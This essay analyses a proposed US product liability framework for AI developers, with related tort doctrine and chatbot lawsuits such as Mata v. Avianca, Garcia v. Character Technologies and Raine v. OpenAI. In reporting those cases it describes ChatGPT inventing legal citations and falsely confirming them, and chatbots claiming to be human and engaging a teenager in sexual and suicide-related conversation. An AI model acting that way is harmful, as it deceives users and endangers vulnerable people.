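# The Center for Humane Technology's product liability framework for AI developers

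## Product liability and the case for applying it to AI

Product liability is the branch of US law that makes manufacturers and sellers answer for the harm their defective products cause. It developed around physical goods such as cars, bottled drinks and medicines, and courts and legislatures have only begun to decide how far it applies to artificial intelligence. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, a 2024 proposal from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), outlines a federal law that would treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. CHT is a US non-profit that campaigns on technology's effects on society and advises lawmakers. Casey Mock, then its policy director, presented the idea on 13 September 2024 in *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*, an episode of CHT's podcast. The framework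 is not a draft bill, and CHT describes it in *Policy in Action* as a resource for policymakers.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

US law applies two standards to accidental harm. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was.

In the nineteenth century neither standard helped most people hurt by a product, because courts generally let them sue only a party they had a contract with. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the New York University law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) ties each later change in the rules to a new technology. The first was the car, which led the court in *MacPherson v. Buick*, early in the twentieth century, to allow a negligence claim against a carmaker that had no contract with the injured driver.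 Mass production then brought strict liability. Judges such as Roger Traynor of California reasoned that consumers could not see inside a factory, while manufacturers could test their goods and spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices. In 1965 the Second Restatement of Torts, a non-binding summary of the law that often guides courts, adopted strict liability for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

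The typical case at that time involved a manufacturing defect, where a unit departs from its blueprint. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. Later plaintiffs more often alleged a design defect, which every unit shares, or a failure to warn about a danger that users would not notice. Strict liability was a poor fit for these claims. A cracked bottle differs visibly from a sound one, but almost any design could be made safer with some trade-off, so a court needs a way to decide how much safety to require.

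Most courts now use a risk-utility test for design defects, which weighs the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost and lost usefulness of a safer design. Suppose a guard would add $10 to the price of a saw and prevent injuries that cost users an average of $40 per saw sold. A saw without the guard would fail the test. If the guard cost $60, or made the saw useless for half its jobs, the maker could probably leave it off. The Third Restatement of 1998 kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, but for design defects it also required the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted that requirement in full, but that a majority use some form of risk-utility test for design and a reasonableness test for warnings.

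A modern design claim therefore resembles a negligence claim, even though product liability is known for being strict. This matters for AI because most AI claims will concern design or warnings. Every user of a given chatbot gets the same underlying code, so a harmful answer is rarely caused by a defect in one copy.

### Why software mostly stayed outside

Product liability applies only to products. The lawyers Berbari and Laws write that a defective toaster clearly qualifies, but that AI is hard to classify because it is intangible. Courts have long excluded services and information from product law. Doctors, accountants and architects sell judgment, a service, and courts held them liable only for carelessness. The information case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the book's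 help. A federal appeals court dismissed their product claims because the ideas in a book are not a product, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey points out that an AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and asks whether its output was more like the chart or the book.

A plaintiff can still sue an AI developer for negligence if the AI system does not count as a product. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to govern the most advanced AI largely by default until regulation arrives. But a negligence claim requires a standard for judging the developer's conduct. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that courts often take the standard for a service from a profession such as medicine or law. Software developers have no settled equivalent. They also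 disclaim all liability in the terms that users must accept. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and opposes a broad expansion of liability, says in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts rejected such disclaimers for physical goods decades ago but let them stand for software.

A plaintiff bringing a product claim can point to a dangerous feature and a feasible safer one, without having to reconstruct what happened inside the company. Bryan Choi, writing in the same Lawfare series as Sharkey, objects that focusing on product features draws scrutiny away from the people who design, test and maintain the system.

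In 2024, Sharkey proposed setting aside the question of tangibility and looking instead at the reasons for product liability, chiefly mass production and the risk of widespread harm. On that view, a general chatbot is a product because it resembles off-the-shelf software, while an agent trained to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service. Sharkey has since moved further from a single label. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that treating all AI as a product will usually prove unworkable and that different uses call for different rules. This criticism applies less to CHT's proposal because it covers only risky systems, but the proposal still treats all of those systems as products. A hiring tool custom-built for one employer would be a product under the framework but quite possibly a service on Sharkey's reasoning.

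### The Center for Humane Technology's argument

CHT argues that developers understand their systems best and hold considerable power over deployers, the businesses that put those systems to use, yet tell them too little about the risks. Liability should fall on the party that can prevent harm at the least cost to society, which legal scholars call the cheapest cost avoider. Some courts already reason this way. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Florida case that Sharkey discusses, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for requiring the driver to look away from the road. The court allowed the app to count as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the danger.

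The same logic applies well to a flaw in a widely used model, because the developer can correct it once for every customer. It is less persuasive when the danger comes from the setting in which the model is used. A hospital that uses a general chatbot to decide which patients to see first knows things about that use that the developer may not. Product law partly addresses this problem through *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey reads the decision as covering later additions that the maker had reason to expect. On that reading, a developer would not be liable for every unexpected use.

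CHT next objects that deployers are liable for flaws that originate upstream, while consumers bear risks they lack the information to judge. Negligence law already applies to AI developers, and in 2025 a federal judge let a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reported. CHT therefore goes too far in *Policy in Action* when it says that consumers harmed by AI have "no meaningful legal recourse". The framework itself makes the more careful claim that existing law leaves "significant uncertainties".

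CHT argues that courts would resolve those uncertainties slowly and differently in each state. Rulings on social media support this argument. A California state court decided that social media platforms were not products, partly because no two users experience the same algorithm in the same way. A federal court in the same state, hearing similar claims, treated features such as endless feeds as products. Tsalidis (2026) of the Future of Life Institute writes in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* that developers were still arguing in July 2026 that state product liability law did not apply to them. A federal statute could settle what counts as a product, but juries would still have to decide what reasonable care required of a particular developer.

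Finally, liability would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, and CHT expects a market in security, auditing and monitoring tools to follow. Congress could set a standard of care without predicting which harms will occur or listing the precautions against them. Sharkey adds a mechanism that CHT leaves mostly implicit. Drug companies learn about side effects after a medicine goes on sale, when far more varied patients take it. The regulator cannot watch thousands of drugs closely, but lawsuits give the companies a reason to keep looking for side effects and to disclose what they find. An AI developer facing similar suits could not rely only on tests done before release.

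### *Mata v. Avianca* as evidence

CHT cites a single case to show that courts cannot cope without new legislation. Roberto Mata sued Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for helpful precedents, and it produced fake ones. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the decisions it cited. Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find the cases. The judge ordered copies, and the two men filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also fabricated. Schwartz did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May.

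Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, payable to the court. In an endnote, CHT wrongly describes this outcome as "damages payable by the user of AI technology, not the developer". Nobody sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so the court never considered whether a chatbot is a product. As the full *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) shows, an old rule requiring lawyers to check what they file was enough for Castel to sanction them. He found that both men had acted in bad faith and remarked that the record would look quite different if they had owned up promptly.

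A better argument for product liability is that ChatGPT confirmed its own fabrication. When Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. That behavior could plausibly be the subject of a design or warning claim. But Avianca lost time and legal fees, and product liability typically compensates physical injury or property damage, so classifying ChatGPT as a product would not by itself have allowed the airline to recover its money.

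A later dispute tests the gap more directly because the developer is the defendant. The insurer Nippon Life, which had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to try to reopen the case and helped produce a stream of meritless filings. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law, none of which is a product claim. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. The case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026) wrote about it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. *Designed to Cross*, a commentary from Stanford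 Law School, argues that the insurer chose the wrong theory because its complaint is really about design, and that a ban on legal use in the terms of service merely shifts blame to the user. If the suit fails because no existing claim fits, it will illustrate CHT's point far better than *Mata* does, though Nippon Life's loss is also purely financial.

### The objection from history, and a reply

Dean Ball objects that the United States has tried this before. In February 2025, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball recounted how Traynor and the scholars Guido Calabresi and William Prosser rebuilt liability in the mid-twentieth century. They expected it to start a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase advocates of AI liability now use, with insurers absorbing the risk. According to Ball, a surge of litigation followed, in which a few plaintiffs won fortunes and most got nothing.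 Vaccine makers went out of business or left the US market, malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and towns that could not afford insurance closed public amenities. Juries had to settle disputed science, such as whether a vaccine caused an illness that appeared weeks later.

Ball's strongest argument is that new products are hard to insure, because insurers price risk from past accidents and a new technology has no such record. Ball offers little evidence beyond timing for the broader charge that liability helped cause much of America's decline since about 1971, and concedes that the evidence on lives saved is mixed. Ball also first wrote that strict liability still applied to design defects, then issued a correction acknowledging the 1998 shift to a risk-utility test. CHT's design standard is a risk-utility test too, so the worst of the history Ball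 describes involves a harsher rule than the one CHT proposes. Ball's remaining worry is that legal limits erode over time, as they did before.

The second essay is more conciliatory than the first. Ball doubts that software's protection can or should last for AI, and asks whether individuals and small businesses should bear the cost of errors they could not have foreseen. One compromise he raises would hold developers to reasonable care and shield those that follow industry best practice. This is close to CHT's plan, which would presume that compliant developers had acted reasonably but let plaintiffs prove otherwise. Ball would prefer an experiment in which AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developer and customer, and participating developers gain immunity from tort claims. A reader commenting on the essay points out that a bystander has no contract with the developer,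 and that the terms a bystander would accept depend on who would pay without one. Ball's contracts could provide for third parties, but those parties would not take part in the negotiations.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) centers on bystanders. The law professor Gabriel Weil was replying to Kevin Frazier, who wrote the AI Frontiers article and wanted Congress to block state AI rules for a time, but much of the reply also answers Ball. Weil argues that without liability, developers have too little reason to protect strangers whom an AI system defrauds, because those strangers can't take their business elsewhere as dissatisfied customers can. He also argues that liability works when experts disagree about the danger. A regulator must decide in advance how much precaution to demand, whereas liability makes developers pay for harm as it occurs, so they pay little if the pessimists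 are wrong.

Weil argues less convincingly that a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for all the harm it does. Vaccines are valuable too, but by Ball's account their makers left the market anyway. A company weighs its liability against its own revenue, and much of the benefit of a vaccine goes to people who never pay for it. Ball and Weil also disagree about the gravest risks. Ball thinks managers tend to ignore potential losses too large for their company to survive, which would make liability weakest for the most capable models, where CHT most wants it to work.

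Part of Weil's argument also counts against CHT's proposal. Weil argues that courts judging reasonable care ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was drunk or texting, and never whether the trip was worth making in an SUV rather than a lighter car. In AI cases, they would probably check whether a developer had used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Weil wants strict liability for that reason, and adds that it would spare companies a patchwork of state compliance rules. CHT chose a duty of reasonable care, which answers some of Ball's fears but gives up the pressure on a developer's largest decisions that Weil considers the main advantage of liability.

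## What the framework would require and when a developer would be liable

### Which systems and companies it covers

The framework applies only to what CHT calls inherently dangerous AI, so a plaintiff would first have to show that the system belongs in that category. A system can qualify because of what the model can do or what people use it for.

The capability category is "dual-use foundation models", a term CHT took from President Biden's 30 October 2023 executive order on AI. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training) that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

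President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress could still use its definition, but because CHT only pointed to the order, a drafter would now have to write the words into the bill. The same applies to the requirement to publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), where CHT again relied on the order. Copying the definition unchanged would keep the parameter threshold, and plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a model meets it because several leading developers do not publish the size of their models.

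A less capable system qualifies if it has one of six high-risk uses:

- decisions that seriously affect someone's access to criminal justice, housing, work, credit, education, health care or insurance
- sorting people by race, religion or other protected traits
- running critical infrastructure
- vehicles, medical devices and product safety systems
- influencing elections or voters
- collecting biometric data without consent

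A companion chatbot such as Character.AI fits none of these. The framework would cover it only if the underlying model counted as dual-use, so a small companion model that encouraged a child to self-harm would probably not be covered, even though CHT's list of harms includes physical injury.

A plaintiff might find a way around this. The first five uses include reasonably foreseeable ones, and the definition doesn't require the injury to come from the high-risk use. Employers foreseeably use general chatbots to screen job applicants, so a court could treat such a chatbot as high-risk even when the injured person was a teenager looking for company. That reading would cover almost every general chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant for the riskiest systems, and it would still exclude an app built purely for companionship. CHT concedes in an endnote that foreseeability may be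 difficult to prove and suggests letting an agency define it.

A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system. Deployers use or operate a system, and they take on a developer's responsibilities if they materially change it. Small businesses are exempt as deployers but not as developers, so a ten-person company that retrained a large model to screen tenants could have the full duties of a manufacturer.

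### The duty of care and the design test

Developers would owe business and individual consumers reasonable care in designing their products and warning about them. This duty would cover foreseeable misuse, so a developer could not escape liability just by showing that the user had broken its rules. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that AI companies acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. The framework is less clear about bystanders, because the duty clause mentions only people who use or misuse the product, while the clauses on remedies refer to any claimant. A person defrauded by someone using a chatbot would need a court to prefer the broader wording to have a claim.

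The liability tests take most of their wording from the Model Uniform Product Liability Act of 1979, which the Michigan Law Revision Commission's *Seventeenth Annual Report* (1982) reprints. The US Department of Commerce wrote the act for the states after businesses complained about the price of liability insurance. A federal task force found those complaints exaggerated but agreed that unstable product law was pushing up premiums, according to *Fortieth Anniversary* (2019), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Congress never enacted the model act. No state adopted it whole, though many borrowed from it, according to McQuade and Weeks's *Restructure and Reform* (2015). CHT's tests are therefore based on an attempt to calm the surge in litigation that Dean Ball blames on mid-century reformers.

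Under the design test, a product is unreasonably unsafe if, at the time of release, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a design that would have prevented it, including any loss of usefulness. The Michigan Law Revision Commission's reprint has nearly the same sentence, with "manufacture" in place of "release". It also lists five kinds of evidence that CHT kept: the warnings supplied, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, how it would affect usefulness, and what new harms it might cause. CHT added a sixth, the precautions common in similar AI systems, such as prompt filters. If rival chatbots already blocked a dangerous kind of request, a plaintiff could cite them as examples of an alternative design.

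Suppose a chatbot causes expected harm of $65 million a year (all figures here are invented). A safeguard would cost $20 million a year and make the chatbot $10 million a year less useful, for a total burden of $30 million. If the safeguard prevents 60% of the harm, or $39 million, the design without it fails the test. If it prevents only 40%, or $26 million, the developer may leave it out. The break-even point is about 46%. The plaintiff must also show that the safeguard would probably have prevented her injury, which is harder the less often the safeguard works.

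CHT left out two of the model act's four kinds of defect. One is a defect in construction, the act's term for a manufacturing defect, which included failing to meet the maker's own performance standards. A developer that publishes standards for its model's behavior could have faced this claim whenever the model fell short, and the plaintiff would not have had to propose a better design. The other is breach of an express warranty, which made a seller liable for an untrue factual claim about a product even if the seller made it in good faith. CHT says that users may rely on a developer's published safety information, but doesn't say what they could recover if it proved false.

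### Warnings and dangers discovered later

In a warning case, jurors would decide whether the developer's instructions were inadequate given the danger at release, and whether the developer could and should have provided the instructions the plaintiff proposes. They could consider what red-teaming would have revealed, what likely users already knew and how plainly the developer explained the risk. The model act was harder on plaintiffs because it required them to prove that a reasonably prudent user would have acted on the warning, and it barred recovery for obvious dangers. CHT dropped both rules, but a plaintiff must still prove that the missing warning caused the injury.

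Both texts also require a manufacturer to respond to dangers that it should have learned about after release. The 1979 text required only reasonable efforts to inform users. CHT adds product updates and recalls. These measures suit software that a developer can correct remotely, but they work less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot get the copies back.

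### Testing and the AI Data Sheet

Apart from liability for injuries, developers would have preventive duties. They would have to test and document each system to a standard at least as stringent as the latest AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reduce the risks "to the extent possible" while telling deployers about remaining weaknesses, and publish an AI Data Sheet. Deployers would also have duties, including impact assessments.

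The NIST document is a poor standard for this purpose. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes it as a set of broad principles, such as safety, fairness and privacy, that leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment. Without set thresholds, a court would struggle to decide whether a company's tests were "at least as stringent" as the document. The words "to the extent possible", by contrast, are too strict if read literally. They would disqualify almost every developer, because a developer can nearly always reduce a risk further by making its product less useful.

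CHT modeled the AI Data Sheet on the safety sheets that US workplace rules require for hazardous chemicals so that downstream users know what they are handling. The AI version would set out the system's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks and the developer's response to them, and the results of red-teaming. Developers would include it in their terms and conditions and, for dual-use models, register it with the Department of Commerce. The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because a model's dangers, unlike a solvent's flammability, depend heavily on its use and can change with an update.

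Compulsory disclosure addresses a weakness of liability. A company that looks for dangers creates a record that plaintiffs can use to prove it knew about them. That proof can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, particularly because no regulator requires them to. CHT's rules would require some of this, but developers would still run their own tests and so decide how thoroughly to investigate.

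### What the presumption adds

A developer that took the preventive steps would gain a rebuttable presumption that it had acted reasonably. CHT's *Policy in Action* presents this as an exchange in which developers reduce risks and receive some protection from liability. The presumption offers less protection than it appears to, because CHT describes its effect as placing the burden of proof on plaintiffs, who must already prove under the framework that a product was more likely than not unsafe.

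In federal civil cases, a party facing a presumption must by default produce some evidence against it, but the burden of persuading the jury does not shift. Suppose the plaintiff's expert in the chatbot case testifies that the safeguard would have prevented 60% of the harm, and the developer's expert says 40%. Without the presumption, the jury decides which figure is more likely, and the developer wins if the jury cannot choose. The same is true with the presumption, because the plaintiff's expert has supplied the required evidence.

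The presumption would matter more to a plaintiff with little evidence beyond the harmful output. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let juries infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child toward suicide, because the cost of proving what went wrong inside the company may deter families from suing. A compliant developer could use the presumption to resist that inference, and the family would still have to pay for experts.

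Compliance already helps defendants without a new statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat meeting safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. The model act contained a similar rule, which Notice & Comment calls a "modest regulatory compliance defense." A product that met government safety standards counted as sound unless the plaintiff proved that a prudent seller would have done more. The act also treated a product that broke those standards as defective unless the seller proved that its choice had been prudent. CHT did not copy this second rule, which would have done more to encourage testing. Under that rule, if the chatbot's developer had skipped the tests, an undecided jury would have had to find for the plaintiff.

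### Who could sue

Any person or company could sue a developer for damages or an injunction. The Attorney General could sue developers and deployers and seek civil penalties, and the Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to make either of them carry out the preventive steps. Private plaintiffs could not sue deployers, which is the only limit the enforcement clause places on what CHT calls a "limited" private right of action. The clause does not cap damages or require a minimum injury or notice period.

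That limit could still leave some victims without a federal claim. If a hospital recklessly used a model that had no defects, an injured patient could sue the hospital only under state law. The model act expressly replaced existing law on the matters it covered, but CHT does not say whether its federal rules would replace state claims. CHT also acknowledges that lawmakers still need to define which harms count. The framework therefore leaves unclear whether Avianca and Nippon Life, whose losses were purely financial, would have a claim.

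### Objections to the standard

CHT sees product liability's focus on safety features rather than procedures as an advantage. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In Choi's view, treating a product as faulty apart from its makers is a legal fiction that may suit goods that are finished when sold, but not AI systems that teams keep adjusting. The criticism has less force against the text of CHT's framework, which regulates a good deal of conduct, from documented testing to updates after release.

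Because AI experts disagree about good practice, Choi suggests judging developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. This alternative also has a drawback. A developer could defend a weak precaution by showing that a respectable part of the industry used it too, whereas under the reasonable care standard a court can find that an entire industry has been careless.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for a different reason, arguing that much of what goes wrong with AI does not result from design choices. Training finds a model's parameters by automated trial and error, so a model may have a dangerous tendency that nobody chose. If the developer missed it by testing too little, asking jurors to compare alternative designs is a roundabout way of asking whether the developer should have tested more. And if an employee overlooked signs that a customer was planning a cyberattack,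 the model may not have been defective. Product liability law also applies only to products a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model stolen before release or used only within the company.

CHT's framework only partly covers unreleased models. Its definition of a developer includes those who build systems for internal use, but both of its tests measure danger at the time of release, so they don't fit a model that was never released. A victim could bring an ordinary negligence claim instead, if the statute left state law in place. But product liability and negligence claims can interfere with each other. Ramakrishnan cites a California case in which the court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent over a design that was not defective.

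Negligence law has gaps too, because it rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent or a child drawn into sexual conversation by a chatbot might therefore have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to models that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Congress could reach the same result faster by defining harm to include these cases, which is a good reason to want a statute, but CHT has not yet proposed such a definition.

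Gabriel Weil objects that reasonable care is too lenient a standard for the most advanced systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the law already applies strict liability to them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also proposes strict liability in a model bill, partly because it considers proving negligence or a defect an "impossible burden" for victims.

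If the invented chatbot earned $50 million a year and the safeguard prevented only 40% of the harm, CHT's test would let the developer omit the safeguard and keep its profit, while victims bore $65 million in harm. Strict liability would turn the profit into a $15 million loss, so the developer would withdraw the chatbot or look for a better safeguard. That would be a good outcome unless the chatbot also benefited people who do not pay for it. If those benefits were worth $40 million a year, withdrawing it would leave society $25 million worse off. Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly because it can account for such benefits.

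Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law does cover the decision to release a product. Pennsylvania's highest court, for instance, has said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This answers Weil's criticism of ordinary negligence law, but it does not help CHT much. CHT's design test requires a safer design that the developer could have adopted at an acceptable cost, and a decision not to release the product would not count as a safer design.

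Both standards are less effective when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in such cases, using the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety program would leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, a $50 million program 0.5% and a $200 million program 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected losses under the three programs are $50 million, $25 million and $5 million. Once the cost of each program is included, the $10 million program is the least expensive, at $60 million in total. Under negligence, spending more might free the developer from liability, which Ramakrishnan sees as a significant incentive to choose the safer programs.

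The figures only partly support that conclusion. If a court would accept the $50 million program as reasonable, the developer saves money by choosing it. But a court that weighed costs against risks would demand the $200 million program, because the extra $150 million would avert $800 million in expected harm. In that case, the developer would still do best to spend $10 million and accept a small chance of ruin, because escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to it.

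Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. A court would make the responsible company pay for those injuries and also for the far larger disaster that the same behavior could have caused. The more near misses there are for every catastrophe, the larger the harm that punitive damages could account for. With 1,000 near misses, that harm could be 1,000 times larger than the most that insurance could cover, but with ten it could be only ten times larger. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, the government may need to approve advanced systems before their release.

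CHT does not mention punitive damages, but a near miss would still have consequences under its framework, because it would alert the developer to a danger that the developer would then have a duty to address. The Department of Commerce could also seek an injunction before anyone was hurt, which would work even against a company that could not pay for the damage. However, the department could enforce only testing, risk reduction and disclosure under the NIST document, which gives a judge no clear point at which a model is too dangerous to release.

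## The chatbot lawsuits and how courts have treated the product question

Congress has not enacted CHT's framework, so people suing over chatbot harms have had to persuade judges that a chatbot is a product under existing state law. One federal judge agreed in May 2025, though only for certain kinds of defect, and the case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling. The question remains open in the largest group of suits, which families and former users have brought against OpenAI in San Francisco.

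### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles that users invent. He grew attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, a month after CHT presented its framework. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The two men had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which the company refused to release, according to the complaint.

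Judge Anne Conway's order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) summarizes the complaint, which combined product liability claims with claims of wrongful death, infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. Much of the complaint concerned how lifelike the chatbots were. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm", showed the dots that signal someone typing and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

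Character.AI's main defense was free speech. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company likened the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment bars courts from using tort law to restrict speech that the public has a right to receive. The company also argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

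Conway rejected both arguments on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the product liability and wrongful death claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported.

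The judge in Garcia's suit ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The Dispatch traces this distinction to earlier cases. Courts refused to treat the games *Mortal Kombat* and *Dungeons & Dragons* as products when plaintiffs blamed the ideas in them for a killing and a suicide. But courts treated Lyft and the dating app Grindr as products because the alleged faults were in the apps' design.

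The line is harder to apply to a chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway acknowledging that Garcia objected partly to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which look like expression. Conway answered that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning would erase her distinction, since a lawyer could blame the harm done by almost any book on the editing process that let a mistake through. A more workable test might be whether the company could fix the defect without deciding what the chatbot may talk about. An age check or a limit on session length would meet that test, but a ban on romantic conversation would not.

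The ruling was also narrower than its publicity suggested. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and the company could have raised both defenses again once there was evidence. A trial judge's opinion also does not bind other courts.

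Character.AI asked to appeal immediately, and Conway refused in July 2025. The free-speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that federal defendants have no automatic right to such an appeal. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The settlement ended the best chance of an early appellate ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned that intermediate wins like Garcia's might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

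### Free speech and legal personhood

A statute declaring AI systems to be products, as CHT proposes, could end the dispute over whether they are products or services. Any company sued under CHT's framework could still raise the speech defense, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the courts.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI lists Conway's doubts about First Amendment protection for chatbots as one of the case's early results. Critics outside CHT link the First Amendment defense to the idea of AI as a legal person. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argue that the First Amendment presumes a speaker who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed, whereas nobody at the company chooses a chatbot's words. They accuse AI companies of treating output as human speech when claiming rights and as the machine's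 own doing when facing blame. Air Canada came closest to claiming personhood for software in 2024, when, by their account, it argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer service chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions.

In its defense, Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech, which listeners can have even when the speaker has no speech rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a restriction on communist propaganda mailed from abroad because the restriction burdened the intended American recipients. A court could protect a chatbot's words on the same basis without treating the chatbot as a person, so denying AI legal personhood would not defeat this defense.

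A broader version of the defense would damage CHT's approach more. Stanger and Schneier report that Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act. If courts agreed, Conway's distinction would no longer help plaintiffs, because the design itself would be speech.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

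The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist".

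OpenAI's answer, filed that November, denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. According to Stanger and Schneier, OpenAI also raised a First Amendment defense, said that Adam had circumvented its safeguards, and noted that it offers ChatGPT "as is". The strength of the last argument depends on the product question, because courts usually accept such disclaimers for software but not for physical goods.

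Other suits soon followed. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits for joint handling and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, but Adam's father opposed it. By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central issue. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

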